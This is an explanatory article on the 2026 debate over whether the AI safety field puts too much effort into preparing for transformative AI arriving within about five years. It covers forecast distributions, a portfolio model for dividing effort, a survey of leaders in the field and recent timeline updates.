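# Whether the AI safety field is overconcentrated on short-timeline worlds

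## Arrival dates, the work that depends on them, and how the dispute began

AI safety is the work of reducing large-scale risks from advanced artificial intelligence, such as the risk that people lose control of it or that a small group uses it to seize power. Most of that work concerns AI systems that do not exist yet. Some forecasters expect them next year, others in the 2040s. The arrival date affects which work is worth doing now. A student who began a doctorate this autumn may finish too late if the systems arrive next year. A plan that relies on today's leading companies may be useless if a company that doesn't exist yet builds the systems in 2045. Since January 2026, people in the field have argued over whether too much of their effort goes into preparing for the early dates.

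### Transformative AI and its arrival date

The systems in question are usually called transformative AI. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defined the term roughly as AI that brings on a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky was writing for Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety work now called Coefficient Giving. Muehlhauser later conceded, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it.

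Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, sets a more concrete threshold in *Broad Timelines* (2026), the point where AI changes civilisation as a whole. His examples are AI that could take over from humanity if its goals diverged from ours, AI that has left half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. A reader objected in the comments that these could happen years apart and that people would argue for years over whether any of them had happened. Ord accepted both points but kept the definition because he wants to forecast the date by which anyone hoping to influence the outcome must have done so. A more precise test, such as AI able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs, would need a second forecast to connect it to that deadline, and forecasters would get stuck on how hard the last 1% of jobs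 is.

Other writers use different thresholds, so two people who name the same year may be predicting different events. In *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), MacAskill and Taylor of the research organisation Forethought use the full automation of AI R&D, the point at which AI systems can do all the research and engineering that improves AI. That could come some time before the wider changes Ord has in mind, though many forecasters expect the gap to be small because automated researchers would quickly build better AI. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists six events that people may be counting down to, from the development of a system with a particular ability to the death of everyone.

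AI timelines are estimates of when AI will reach a stated threshold, such as transformative AI. People often give a single year, but an arrival-date distribution holds more information because it assigns a probability to every possible date. Daniel Kokotajlo publishes his full distribution. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, he left OpenAI in mid-2024 and then founded the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Ord uses Kokotajlo's distribution from early 2026 as an example; its threshold is AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually every cognitive task.

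If we picture 100 equally likely futures, that AI arrives in 2028 more often than in any other year, which makes 2028 the mode, or most likely year. But it has arrived by then in only 27 of the 100. The median is 2030, the date by which it has arrived in half of them. The 80% interval leaves out the ten earliest and ten latest arrivals, and runs from 2027 to some point after 2050.

These figures differ because the distribution is skewed. The AI cannot arrive before today but could arrive decades from now, so the probability is concentrated in the near years and thins out along a long tail. Stretching the tail would leave the mode unchanged, move the median a little and move the far end of the interval a lot. Ord also divides the probability by US presidential term, and the right-hand column here shows the running total.

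| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| To January 2029 | 28% | 28% |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% | 63% |
| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% | 76% |
| Later | 24% | – |

Confusing the mode with the median has caused real trouble. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* complains that several newspapers took the most likely year from the group's old forecast, set it beside a median-based date from the new one, and reported the difference as a delay. Part of that delay was only the gap between two kinds of number. (The curve itself is already out of date as a forecast. In November Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, with Kokotajlo among them, put the chance of such AI arriving before 2028 at 35–65%.)

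The meanings of "short" and "long" have also changed. Ord credits the policy researcher Helen Toner with observing that, before ChatGPT, "short timelines" meant something like 10 to 20 years, which is about what many people now call long. In this dispute, a short-timeline world is a possible future in which transformative AI arrives within about five years of the time of writing, and a longer-timeline world is one in which it arrives later. MacAskill and Taylor use fixed dates instead, comparing futures in which AI R&D is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

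### Who makes up the field

The AI safety field consists of the people and organisations whose main aim is to reduce large-scale risks from advanced AI. Technical researchers try to train AI systems to behave as intended, examine their internal workings for signs of trouble, or design safeguards that would hold even if a system were working against its makers. Others work on policy, law and forecasting, or recruit and train newcomers. They work in AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, independent groups such as Redwood Research, universities and government institutes. Philanthropic funders pay for much of the work outside the companies and governments.

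The AI safety field is small. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* lists the known organisations and estimates the staff of each, for a total of about 1,100 full-time equivalents in 2025, 600 of them technical and 500 non-technical. The same author's figure for 2022 was 400, 300 of them technical, so the field grew by about 40% a year, and its non-technical side grew much faster than its technical side. The 2025 total is probably too low, since readers named organisations that the search had missed. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, guesses that the safety staff at the AI companies might all fit on one transatlantic flight.

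Much of the argument about timelines takes place among effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Their movement overlaps with the AI safety field, but many effective altruists work on global poverty or farm animals, and many safety researchers would not call themselves effective altruists. Ord directs his criticism mainly at the movement and is less sure that it holds for the whole field.

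### Payoff lag

Payoff lag is the time between starting a project and its main effect. It varies enormously across the things people in the field do.

Safety plans inside an AI company are among the quickest kinds of work to become useful. They can matter within months, as soon as the company has a next model. In these plans, staff decide which existing techniques they would apply to that model, who would check the results, and what finding would make them hold back a release. MacAskill and Taylor count detailed plans of this sort, built on ready-to-use techniques, among the most valuable work if AI R&D is fully automated by 2027.

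A policy campaign is harder to match to an arrival date, because the time it takes to have an effect depends on where it begins. A campaign to win the last few votes for a bill already before a legislature could have an effect within the session. One that starts by backing sympathetic candidates for state or junior national office has to wait for them to win, and then for some of them to rise to influential posts. MacAskill and Taylor give the second kind as an example of work that suits arrival in 2035 or 2045.

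A PhD commonly takes three to six years, depending on the country and the subject, and its main effect may come after that, through the research or advice that the training makes possible. But a student may publish something useful in the second year.

Founding a research field takes longer still. Someone has to identify the questions, persuade funders that they are real, and train people who then train others. When Ord first met Allan Dafoe, about ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found a field he called AI governance, and Ord did not understand what he meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and many governments want their advice. If transformative AI had arrived in 2019, very little of this would have existed.

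If F(t) is the probability that transformative AI arrives within t years, a project that takes L years to make a difference has a probability of 1 − F(L) of doing so before it arrives. Ord estimates that a book needs about five years, counting the planning, the book deal, the writing, the publisher's schedule and a year or more to find readers. On his own distribution, which is wider than Kokotajlo's and has its median in 2038, the chance of arrival within five years is about 1 in 5, so the book has about an 80% chance of being in time. On Kokotajlo's distribution from early 2026, the same book had only about an even chance. The two forecasts use somewhat different thresholds for what counts as arrival, but most of the gap comes from the shapes of their curves.

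The formula is too harsh because it treats lateness as total failure. Ord says only that plans that come to fruition after the threshold are likely to face serious disruption. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* points out that people could also hand unfinished research to AI researchers once those exist, and that even a very incomplete line of work would give them a direction to follow. Handing over a partly trained student or a partly built political coalition is harder.

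### How the dispute began

The forecasts that made 2027 a famous date came first, and the argument about how the field should divide its effort followed.

- June 2024: Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness*, in which he called it strikingly plausible that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027.
- April 2025: Kokotajlo and his co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research during that year, although the AI Futures Project has since stressed that they were never confident of the date.
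- 15 January 2026: Ord answered a call for debate topics on the Effective Altruism Forum, Tremlett's *Propose a debate topic* (2026), with the statement "EAs aren't giving enough weight to longer AI timelines", and added that what should be a hedge against early arrival had become a bet on it.
- 22 January 2026: MacAskill and Taylor published their research note, which disputes the common view that effort always counts for more in short-timeline worlds.
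- 27 January to 2 February 2026: forum members voted on ten topics, and Ord's did not come close, with a score of 20 against 59 for the leader in Tremlett's *Vote on our next debate week (CLOSED)* (2026), where late votes may have shifted the figures a little.
- 2 March 2026: the forum's organisers announced, in Tremlett's *Help me refine the Forum's-choice debate topic* (2026), that they had vetoed the two leading topics, so the third-placed one won, and EA Forum's *AGI & Animals Debate Week* duly took up whether AI that goes well for humans will go well for animals.
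- 18 March 2026: Ord posted "Broad Timelines" on the forum, having already given a version of it as a talk in San Francisco, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied that he agreed with much of it but still thought most people should focus on short timelines.
- 2 July 2026: Ord recorded a long interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, which came out on 6 August as Wiblin's *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026) and in which he argued for spreading the field's work across early and late dates.

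The question is whether the field puts too large a share of its people and money into work that is useful mainly if transformative AI arrives within about five years, and too little into work that is useful if it arrives later.

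## What "overconcentrated" would mean

Calling a share too large implies some idea of the right size, but Ord did not give one in the comment that set off the dispute. Writing in Tremlett's thread, he called current practice "less of a hedge and more of a full-on bet" and added that effective altruists were neglecting many opportunities that would be useful only if AI took longer.

Hedging and betting differ in degree. In his later essay for Forethought, Ord describes a hedge as giving early arrival somewhat more weight than its probability alone warrants. A community that puts the chance of early arrival at 30% is hedging if it devotes 45% of its effort to that case, and betting if it devotes 90%. Showing that the field has made a bet doesn't show that it is overconcentrated, because effort might do so much more good in the early worlds that the bet is right even if early arrival is unlikely.

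Two forum members tried to improve Ord's wording. Dylan Richardson thought that the typical effective altruist's timelines were fine and that only some people and groups, such as the one behind *AI 2027*, had gone to extremes. Ord answered that his point would stand even if the community's median date were correct, because half the probability would still fall on later dates, for which the community was doing too little. Richardson agreed, but predicted that the wording would draw people back into the older argument over dates. EdoArad wanted to drop the reference to the community and ask, for example, where the next $100,000 for AI safety should go.

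### Beliefs, portfolio and messages

Richardson had reason to worry, because people use nearly the same words for three different complaints. Someone who objects to the field's "short timelines" may mean that its members expect AI too soon, that they do too little to prepare for AI arriving late, given what they expect, or that they give the public too early a date.

The bluntest complaint is about beliefs. In *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, Bouchard (2025) told effective altruists that artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) was "not even close". The post cited a survey in which 76% of AI experts thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce it. This is a dispute about forecasts. Kokotajlo and his colleagues have since moved their forecast dates earlier.

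A portfolio can be overconcentrated even if the forecasts behind it are right. Suppose everyone in a community accepts Kokotajlo's distribution from early 2026, which has a median of 2030, and works only on projects that are useful only if AI arrives by then. They would have prepared nothing for the 37% chance they assign to AI arriving after January 2033.

People can slide into this position by treating one date as their whole forecast. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Ord's Forethought essay had often heard "good rationalists", members of a community that overlaps heavily with AI safety, talk as though the median were the estimate, though this is one person's impression. Conversely, people could expect AI too soon and still divide their work well, if worlds where AI arrives early deserve most of the effort for some other reason.

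The complaint about messages mostly concerns the title of *AI 2027*. In the comments on the Forethought essay, a reader pointed out that Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031 when the scenario came out, and asked why the title named an earlier year than either. One of the authors replied that 2027 had been Kokotajlo's median when they started writing, that changing the dates in a near-final draft would have been a lot of work, and that the others found the year plausible enough. The reader still thought a later year would have been wiser, because many people will dismiss the authors and miss their point once 2027 has passed quietly. Another commenter suggested the opposite, that experts should perhaps warn the public about a serious danger that may come sooner than people expect, even if it is less than 50% likely by the date they name.

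Cotton-Barratt (2015) raised this worry before the scenario was published, in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He warned that if work on early arrival grew large enough to convey confidence that AI was coming soon, it might look silly when AI didn't arrive on schedule, which would make it harder to win attention for the possibility of later arrival. People who name an early year lose credibility only if AI comes later, so the damage falls on the worlds that Ord thinks the field neglects. Ord suggests telling policymakers that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040.

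Ord himself has made two different complaints. His January comment is about the portfolio. In the March essay he was less sure of that complaint, writing that the field hedges strongly and may have moved from hedging to betting, but that the full portfolio is hard to know. In July he made a complaint about beliefs, telling Wiblin that some of his colleagues and friends had gone "a little bit too overboard on overconfidence on short timelines". The two complaints need different evidence. A survey of forecasts can show whether people expect AI too soon, but not what they work on.

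### A test for the portfolio

A simple model makes the portfolio complaint precise. Each scenario has a probability p, a leverage w, and an amount of effort x devoted to it. Leverage is how much good a unit of effort does if the scenario comes true, measured at the same level of effort for every scenario.

The model also needs a rule for how returns diminish, usually a logarithmic one, in which each doubling of effort adds the same benefit. Cotton-Barratt justifies this on the grounds that we don't know how hard the problem is. If it might take anywhere from ten to ten thousand researcher-years, going from 10 to 20 raises the chance of success about as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

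The expected benefit from a scenario is then p × w × ln(x), and the next unit of effort there adds about p × w / x. If this marginal benefit is higher in one scenario than in another, moving effort to the first increases the total expected benefit. The total is highest when the marginal benefits are equal, which happens when each scenario's share of the effort is proportional to its p × w.

Suppose short-timeline worlds have a probability of 0.3 and a leverage of 2, while longer-timeline worlds have a probability of 0.7 and a leverage of 1. Multiplying probability by leverage gives 0.6 and 0.7, so the best share for the short-timeline worlds is 0.6 / 1.3, or 46%. The hedge is the 16 percentage points by which that share exceeds their 30% probability.

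If the field actually puts 80% of its effort into the short worlds, the next unit of effort is worth 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75 there and 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5 in the longer worlds, about 4.7 times as much. This also answers EdoArad's question about the next $100,000. With the same probabilities, the 80% share would be justified only if leverage were about 9.3 times higher in the short worlds than in the longer ones.

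Whether the field is overconcentrated depends on the forecast. If short-timeline worlds have a probability of 0.6, their best share is 75%, so an actual share of 80% is only slightly too high.

| Probability of short worlds | Their leverage (longer worlds = 1) | Best share for short worlds | Value of the next unit in longer worlds, relative to short, if the actual share is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
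| 0.3 | 1 | 30% | 9.3 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 46% | 4.7 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 75% | 1.3 |
| 0.3 | 9.3 | 80% | 1.0 |

The model also shows how much harm a wrong division does. With a probability of 0.3 and a leverage of 2, putting 80% into the short worlds is as bad as losing about a quarter of the budget and dividing the rest perfectly. With a probability of 0.6, the equivalent loss is under 1%. So a field could be somewhat off its best division without much harm, and the complaint that it is overconcentrated matters only if the gap is wide.

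The neglectedness of short worlds is easy to count twice. People often say that short worlds have more leverage because fewer people will have worked on them by the time it matters. MacAskill and Taylor's note for Forethought uses "leverage" for the whole expected impact of a strategy in a given scenario, which includes the effect of neglectedness. The formula already accounts for neglectedness by dividing by x, so anyone who also raises w because short worlds are neglected will give them too large a share.

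The formula gives the best division for a group, but people who choose separately may miss it. With a probability of 0.6 and a leverage of 2, the products are 1.2 for the short worlds and 0.4 for the longer ones. If a thousand people each compare those products without checking what the others are doing, they all choose the short worlds, and the share is 100% when it should be 75%. Again, this happens even though nobody is wrong about dates or leverage.

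Cotton-Barratt used much the same reasoning in 2015 but reached the opposite conclusion: he suspected that people were doing too little to prepare for early arrival. He counted arrival within 20 years as early and arrival in the following 50 years as late. He asked colleagues at the institute to estimate three ratios. Their median answers were that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, that work done now would be 1.5 times as relevant to early arrival, and that the late problem would receive 10 times as much total work before a solution was needed. Multiplying these ratios makes extra work on early arrival about 3.3 times as valuable as extra work on late arrival.

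He did not rely on the result. His colleagues' guesses about total work ranged from 1.4 to 30, which would move the answer from about 0.5 to about 10. In a second model, where work done today attracts more work later, the late problem was 1.5 times as valuable as the early one. He thought the truth was somewhere between the two. His suspicion in 2015 and Ord's in 2026 are compatible, because the probability of early arrival and the amount of work on that scenario may both have changed a lot in eleven years.

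### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that each project is useful in only one kind of world. MacAskill and Taylor note that many strategies help across a range of dates, and that research aimed at early arrival also builds a community that can turn to other problems if AI takes longer. Suppose that each unit of effort for short worlds counts as a fraction t of a unit in longer worlds, and that work for longer worlds doesn't help in short ones. In the illustrative case, the best share for short worlds then rises from 46% to 46% / (1 − t). At t = 0.42 it reaches 80%, so an 80% share would no longer be overconcentrated. If work for longer worlds also helps in short ones, the best share falls.

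The simple formula also leaves out time. If timelines turn out to be longer, people will have years to do more work suited to them. Suppose this later work will be worth F times today's budget and can fully replace work done now. The best share for short worlds today then becomes 46% × (1 + F), which reaches 80% when F is 0.73. A field that kept going into the 2030s would easily exceed that value of F. The simple formula is therefore a fair test only for work that cannot wait. MacAskill and Taylor hold that such work exists, because some strategies for longer timelines lose value if nobody starts them now.

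In richer models, a funder chooses when to spend as well as what to spend on. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* models a philanthropist who spends on research and on influence over AI development, with growing capital, diminishing returns and competition for influence. It also allows for a "fire alarm", a clear warning shortly before AGI arrives.

The logarithmic form is itself a guess. If returns follow a square root instead, so that four times the effort brings twice the benefit, the best shares are proportional to the square of p × w. The share for short worlds in the first case then falls slightly, to 42%, but with a probability of 0.6 it rises to 90%, and a field that put 80% of its effort into short worlds would be doing too little for them. These numbers can't show whether the field is overconcentrated without a count of who works on what.

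Such a count would need a rule for sorting projects, and people in the field also disagree about that. One commenter on Ord's essay rejected his premise that the field hedges strongly against early arrival. The commenter argued that the field does too little to slow AI down and too much research on making AI systems behave as intended, which is unlikely to succeed in time if AI comes early. The commenter also said that almost none of the research on other AI problems asks how to solve them on a short schedule. By that standard, much work that looks urgent would not count as work on short-timeline worlds.

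### Whose portfolio

EdoArad's objection was partly about tact. He told Ord that people often hear talk of a movement's portfolio as a fight over fixed resources, and that a debate about the work itself might shift the portfolio just as well and bring in new people. Ord replied in Tremlett's thread that he could not leave the community out of his claim, because whether the claim is true depends on which community one means. He meant people who try to respond to the danger rationally and altruistically and who coordinate to some extent. He said that most citizens and politicians are not giving too little thought to AI arriving late.

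That concession allows a defence of the field. In the formula, x is all the relevant effort in the world, by anyone. If everyone else ignores early arrival, a small group that devotes itself to it may be balancing the world's portfolio, even if its own looks lopsided. In the comments on Bouchard's post, the forum user Mjreard made a similar argument about focusing on AI over other causes. Mjreard would have liked a bigger movement that could hedge more, but thought it reasonable for one with a few hundred people and a few hundred million dollars a year to stake them on something so important that nobody else was working on effectively.

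Arepo, another forum member, replied that a modest chance of transformative AI this decade could not settle the matter. The answer also depends on how likely it is to arrive later, and on what the same money could have done about other dangers, such as nuclear war.

When the choice is between preparing for early and late arrival, the numbers can strongly favour the specialists. Outsiders' work on longer-timeline worlds has the same effect as work the field itself will do later. In the illustrative case, once outsiders spend about 1.2 times the field's budget on useful preparation for late arrival, the field should put its whole budget into short-timeline worlds.

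The defence works only if that outside preparation exists. Ord agrees that governments do too little to prepare for early arrival, and told Wiblin that theirs is the bigger mistake. He compares them with a town beside a volcano where some experts expect an eruption within a year and others in ten years or more. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon, and earthworks to divert the lava if there is time to build them. Suppose the council does neither, and the town's few volcanologists all write evacuation plans. They have good reason to start there, because the council has neglected evacuation, but no one is building the earthworks.

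Ord still faults the field for roughly this reason. A government indifferent to transformative AI has no reason to begin many of the slow projects he has in mind, such as developing alternatives to current alignment methods or institutions for a world with little work left for people. He also mentions an international alternative to a single dominant national AI programme. He says a European alternative would be pointless if AI were two years away, but could be the most important thing to work on if it were ten years away.

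He asks the field, and governments, to make sure somebody is working on each plausible timeframe, but he doesn't ask each person to spread their effort across dates. He thinks those who can achieve something now should carry on, and those with a rare chance to build an institution or rise to influence over a decade should not give it up because AI might come first. This standard is much weaker than the formula's. A field with 5% of its people working on late arrival would meet it, whereas the formula gives 54% in the illustrative case if none of the work could wait or serve both kinds of world.

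## How likely later arrival is, and whether the field agreed on 2027

In the worked example, giving 80% of the effort to early arrival was far too much when the probability of early arrival was 0.3, but nearly right when it was 0.6. So whether the field puts too much effort into early arrival depends on how likely early arrival is. Many news outlets reported *AI 2027* as a precise prediction, which could give the impression that the field had agreed on that year.

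### What the scenario's authors meant by the year

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) presented one detailed scenario as their best guess at what the arrival of superhuman AI might look like. In November 2025 they added a note "to prevent misunderstandings", explaining that at publication 2027 had been their most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), but their medians were somewhat later. The launch post, *Introducing AI 2027*, suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that events would move more slowly in about four out of five futures.

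Kokotajlo was the most prominent member of the short-timelines camp, but his early-2026 forecast gave only a 27% chance of arrival by the end of 2028. Ord imagines him explaining that forecast to a clever policymaker, who would conclude that Kokotajlo had no idea when the AI would arrive, because it could be next year or six presidential terms away. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten quoted its writer, Kokotajlo's co-author Scott Alexander, as giving a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, where AGI meant AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs.

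A one-in-four chance of something that large within two or three years is still a good reason to prepare for it, but these authors thought it would probably not happen by the end of 2027.

### What the field's leaders expected in February 2026

The best evidence about the wider field comes from a survey of people attending the 2026 Summit on Existential Security. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs this small event for leaders working on threats to humanity's survival, including those from AI. The organisers collected answers in February, before the summit, and 59 respondents agreed to share theirs publicly.

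The survey defined AGI as AI that can fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. A job counted if machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people, whether or not anyone had adopted them. This definition includes a lot of physical work. Several respondents said this made their estimates later, and one would have given a date one to three years earlier for computer jobs alone.

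The median respondent gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2033, and the mean answer was 2034. The middle half of the answers ran from 2031 to 2036, and the full range from 2027 to 2045. Only 22% of respondents gave AGI at least even odds by 2030, while 73% did so by 2035. Among the 48 people who also named a date for a 25% chance, the median was 2030.

The earliest answer to the main question was 2027, and more than three-quarters of these people thought AGI would more likely than not come after 2030. The two medians together suggest that a typical respondent gave roughly a one-in-three chance of AGI within five years. With physical work left out, that chance might have been closer to one in two. At those probabilities, effort would have to do about four to eight times as much good in short-timeline worlds as in longer-timeline ones to justify giving the short-timeline worlds 80% of the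 total.

The organisers also asked whether the community should put more or less into various problems than it does now, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Human takeover with the help of AI, such as a permanent authoritarian state, averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more work on it. Takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, averaged −0.14, but respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more work on it, while those who expected AGI later leaned substantially towards less.

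Respondents with earlier dates also tended to see a higher risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment (the correlation was weak, at −0.25). People who think the risk is high have a separate reason to want more work on misaligned AI, so the split does not prove that dates drive the field's priorities. The question also concerned changes from the present level, so the answers do not show how respondents would divide the whole budget. When the organisers let people choose up to three sub-fields to receive significantly more resources, only 15% chose technical AI safety research, which ranked tenth of 14, while advocacy and policy ranked near the top.

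Several people questioned whether the sample represented the field. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, said the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with one cluster of views, pointed them to memos by prominent members of that cluster, polled them, and presented the result as agreement among leaders. He guessed that the cluster represented about 30% of thinking on AI safety and existential risk. He also thought the resource question was confusing, because some people would have answered as if the total budget were fixed and others as if everything could grow.

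An organiser accepted that the event drew from a particular group but thought the memos had mattered less than Kulveit implied, because many people had probably answered before reading them. Another commenter listed five groups that might be missing, including the movement to pause AI, academic machine-learning researchers and people around Anthropic. An attendee replied that about two and a half of the five had decent representation.

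The forum user titotal pointed out that a survey of AI safety leaders will lean toward early dates because of a selection effect: people who think AGI is far off are less likely to devote their careers to AI safety, let alone become leaders in it. Academic researchers gave much later dates in a large 2023 survey, in which the middle half of answers for the full automation of work ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120. Some other groups missing from the leaders' survey might have made its answers earlier. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in early 2025 that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" would almost certainly arrive by 2030.

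These objections make 2033 a poor estimate of when AGI will arrive. They lend much less support to the idea that the field agreed on 2027, because even a sample that leaned toward early dates showed no consensus on that year.

### Ord's argument from disagreement

Ord argues in a Forethought essay that nearly everyone should have a broad distribution over arrival dates, because well-informed, intelligent people disagree about them by decades. Anyone who holds a narrow range of years must think it very unlikely that an equally capable person who disagrees sees the matter more clearly, although between equals that happens half the time. The people who disagree also come from different fields and bring evidence and rules of thumb that no individual is well placed to judge.

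He adds that most of the experts already do. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil each forecast when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their probability curves had the same lopsided shape and overlapped a great deal. Ord thinks it would be reasonable to average the probabilities the three gave for each year. He also cites a 2023 collection by the research organisation Epoch AI in which every leading estimate had an 80% interval at least 50 years wide. His own distribution has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years.

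The argument works well against anyone who is sure of a year. It is a much weaker guide to how much probability to put on the next five years, because two broad distributions can differ on that. Ord cites Kokotajlo's early-2026 curve as an example of a suitably broad distribution. That curve puts about half of its probability in those five years, while Ord's own puts a fifth there.

In his March 2026 reply to Ord, Greenblatt agreed that a forecast should span a wide range. He gave about a 25% chance of full automation of AI R&D in less than two and a half years and 50% in less than five. He said that deferring to other experts did not lengthen his timelines by much. It widened his distribution a little and moved the median later, but it also raised his probability of very early arrival because some of the experts are more bullish than he is. He thought there were good arguments for his view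 but admitted that they were not clear-cut and that there was no consensus.

How far someone should shift their forecast toward other people's depends on how much weight they give those forecasts. If someone who sees a 50% chance of arrival within five years gives a quarter of the weight to a person who says 20%, the combined estimate is 42.5%. With equal weights, it is 35%. Greenblatt and Ord differ partly because they use different thresholds.

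### Whose forecasts have done well

A poor forecasting record would be a good reason to give some experts less weight. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that the general public and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in geopolitical prediction, had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, but reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have worked well.

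Benjamin Todd, a founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, acknowledges that some of his own forecasts were wrong. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one such problem in September 2026 and had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

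Cotra had a similar experience. In January 2026, her median forecast was that by the end of the year the best AI would succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), written in early March, reports that a new model had already reached about 12 hours, up from five, although the estimate was very noisy, with a 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours.

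This record somewhat weakens Ord's argument, because much of the probability of late arrival comes from superforecasters and academic researchers. Lee (2026) reports in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that LEAP, a panel of experts and superforecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May 2026, had a median of 2050 for AGI. The panel defined AGI as AI that surpasses the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical tasks for at most five times the cost of a human. This standard is easier to meet than Kokotajlo's, which requires AI to match top experts at virtually every cognitive task, so the difference in definitions cannot explain why the panel's median was 20 years later than his median of 2030. Todd's scoring included forecasts that he and others had made for this panel.

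Most forecasters did, however, correctly expect no large effects on economic output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there have been none. Ord's examples of transformative AI include a capability, the ability to take over the world, and two effects, mass unemployment and faster technological progress. The past 18 months are strong evidence for earlier dates for capability thresholds, but much weaker evidence about when AI will have these kinds of effects.

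### How the forecasts moved

Forecasts had been getting shorter for years before *AI 2027*. The average forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting website, fell from about 50 years to about five within five years. By early 2025 Lifland had also taken into account that early versions of the group's forecasting model gave earlier dates than he expected, and that AI did better than he would have guessed on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks.

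Over the rest of 2025 his dates moved later. His median for AI that outperforms top experts was 2031 in April. He moved it to 2033 in July, after correcting errors in the model and seeing evidence that AI tools were slowing some programmers down, and to 2035 in November, after early results from a rebuilt model. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) presents the rebuilt model and compares it with cruder methods. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI companies, then about $20 billion a year, which would reach $100 trillion at the end of 2031 if it kept growing about fourfold annually. The group gave this method some weight but noted that revenue trends change all the time and that nobody knows what revenue would correspond to AGI.

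In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as their scenario predicted. They later raised the estimate to about 75%. At 65%, the period from fully automated coding to superintelligence, which the scenario fits into 2027, would last from late 2027 to mid-2029.

Forecasts then started to move earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their timelines were only slightly shorter than before, and that they were somewhat more confident in them because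 the modelling had improved.

Less than three months later they changed their minds sharply. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of an effect that large by November had been less than 4%.

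The November update's main threshold is a "superhuman AI researcher". A company has one when it would rather do its research with AI alone than with the best human team in the world and no AI. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given this even odds of arriving before 2029. In November everyone who wrote the update thought it would likely arrive in 2027. Their estimate of a 35–65% chance before 2028 is for the next stage, AI that can automate all white-collar work.

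The authors tried several methods, which gave dates for the superhuman researcher from February 2027 to mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the methods rely on METR's estimate or on AI companies' reports of their own productivity, and errors in those figures would affect several methods at once. METR would not have been surprised by a true speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The authors also said that their analysis of why the August model had failed was highly preliminary.

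Other people had moved in the same direction, with different events in mind:

- Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon'*, reported that Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years, meaning human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities.
- The alignment researcher Paul Christiano told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that there was a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slowed development down.
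- The interviewer himself now expects superintelligence by 2030, as Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, explains. His earlier median was 2032 for a lower threshold, AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a person does.
- The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*.
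- Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, his term for AI that can do the kinds of thinking that people typically can.

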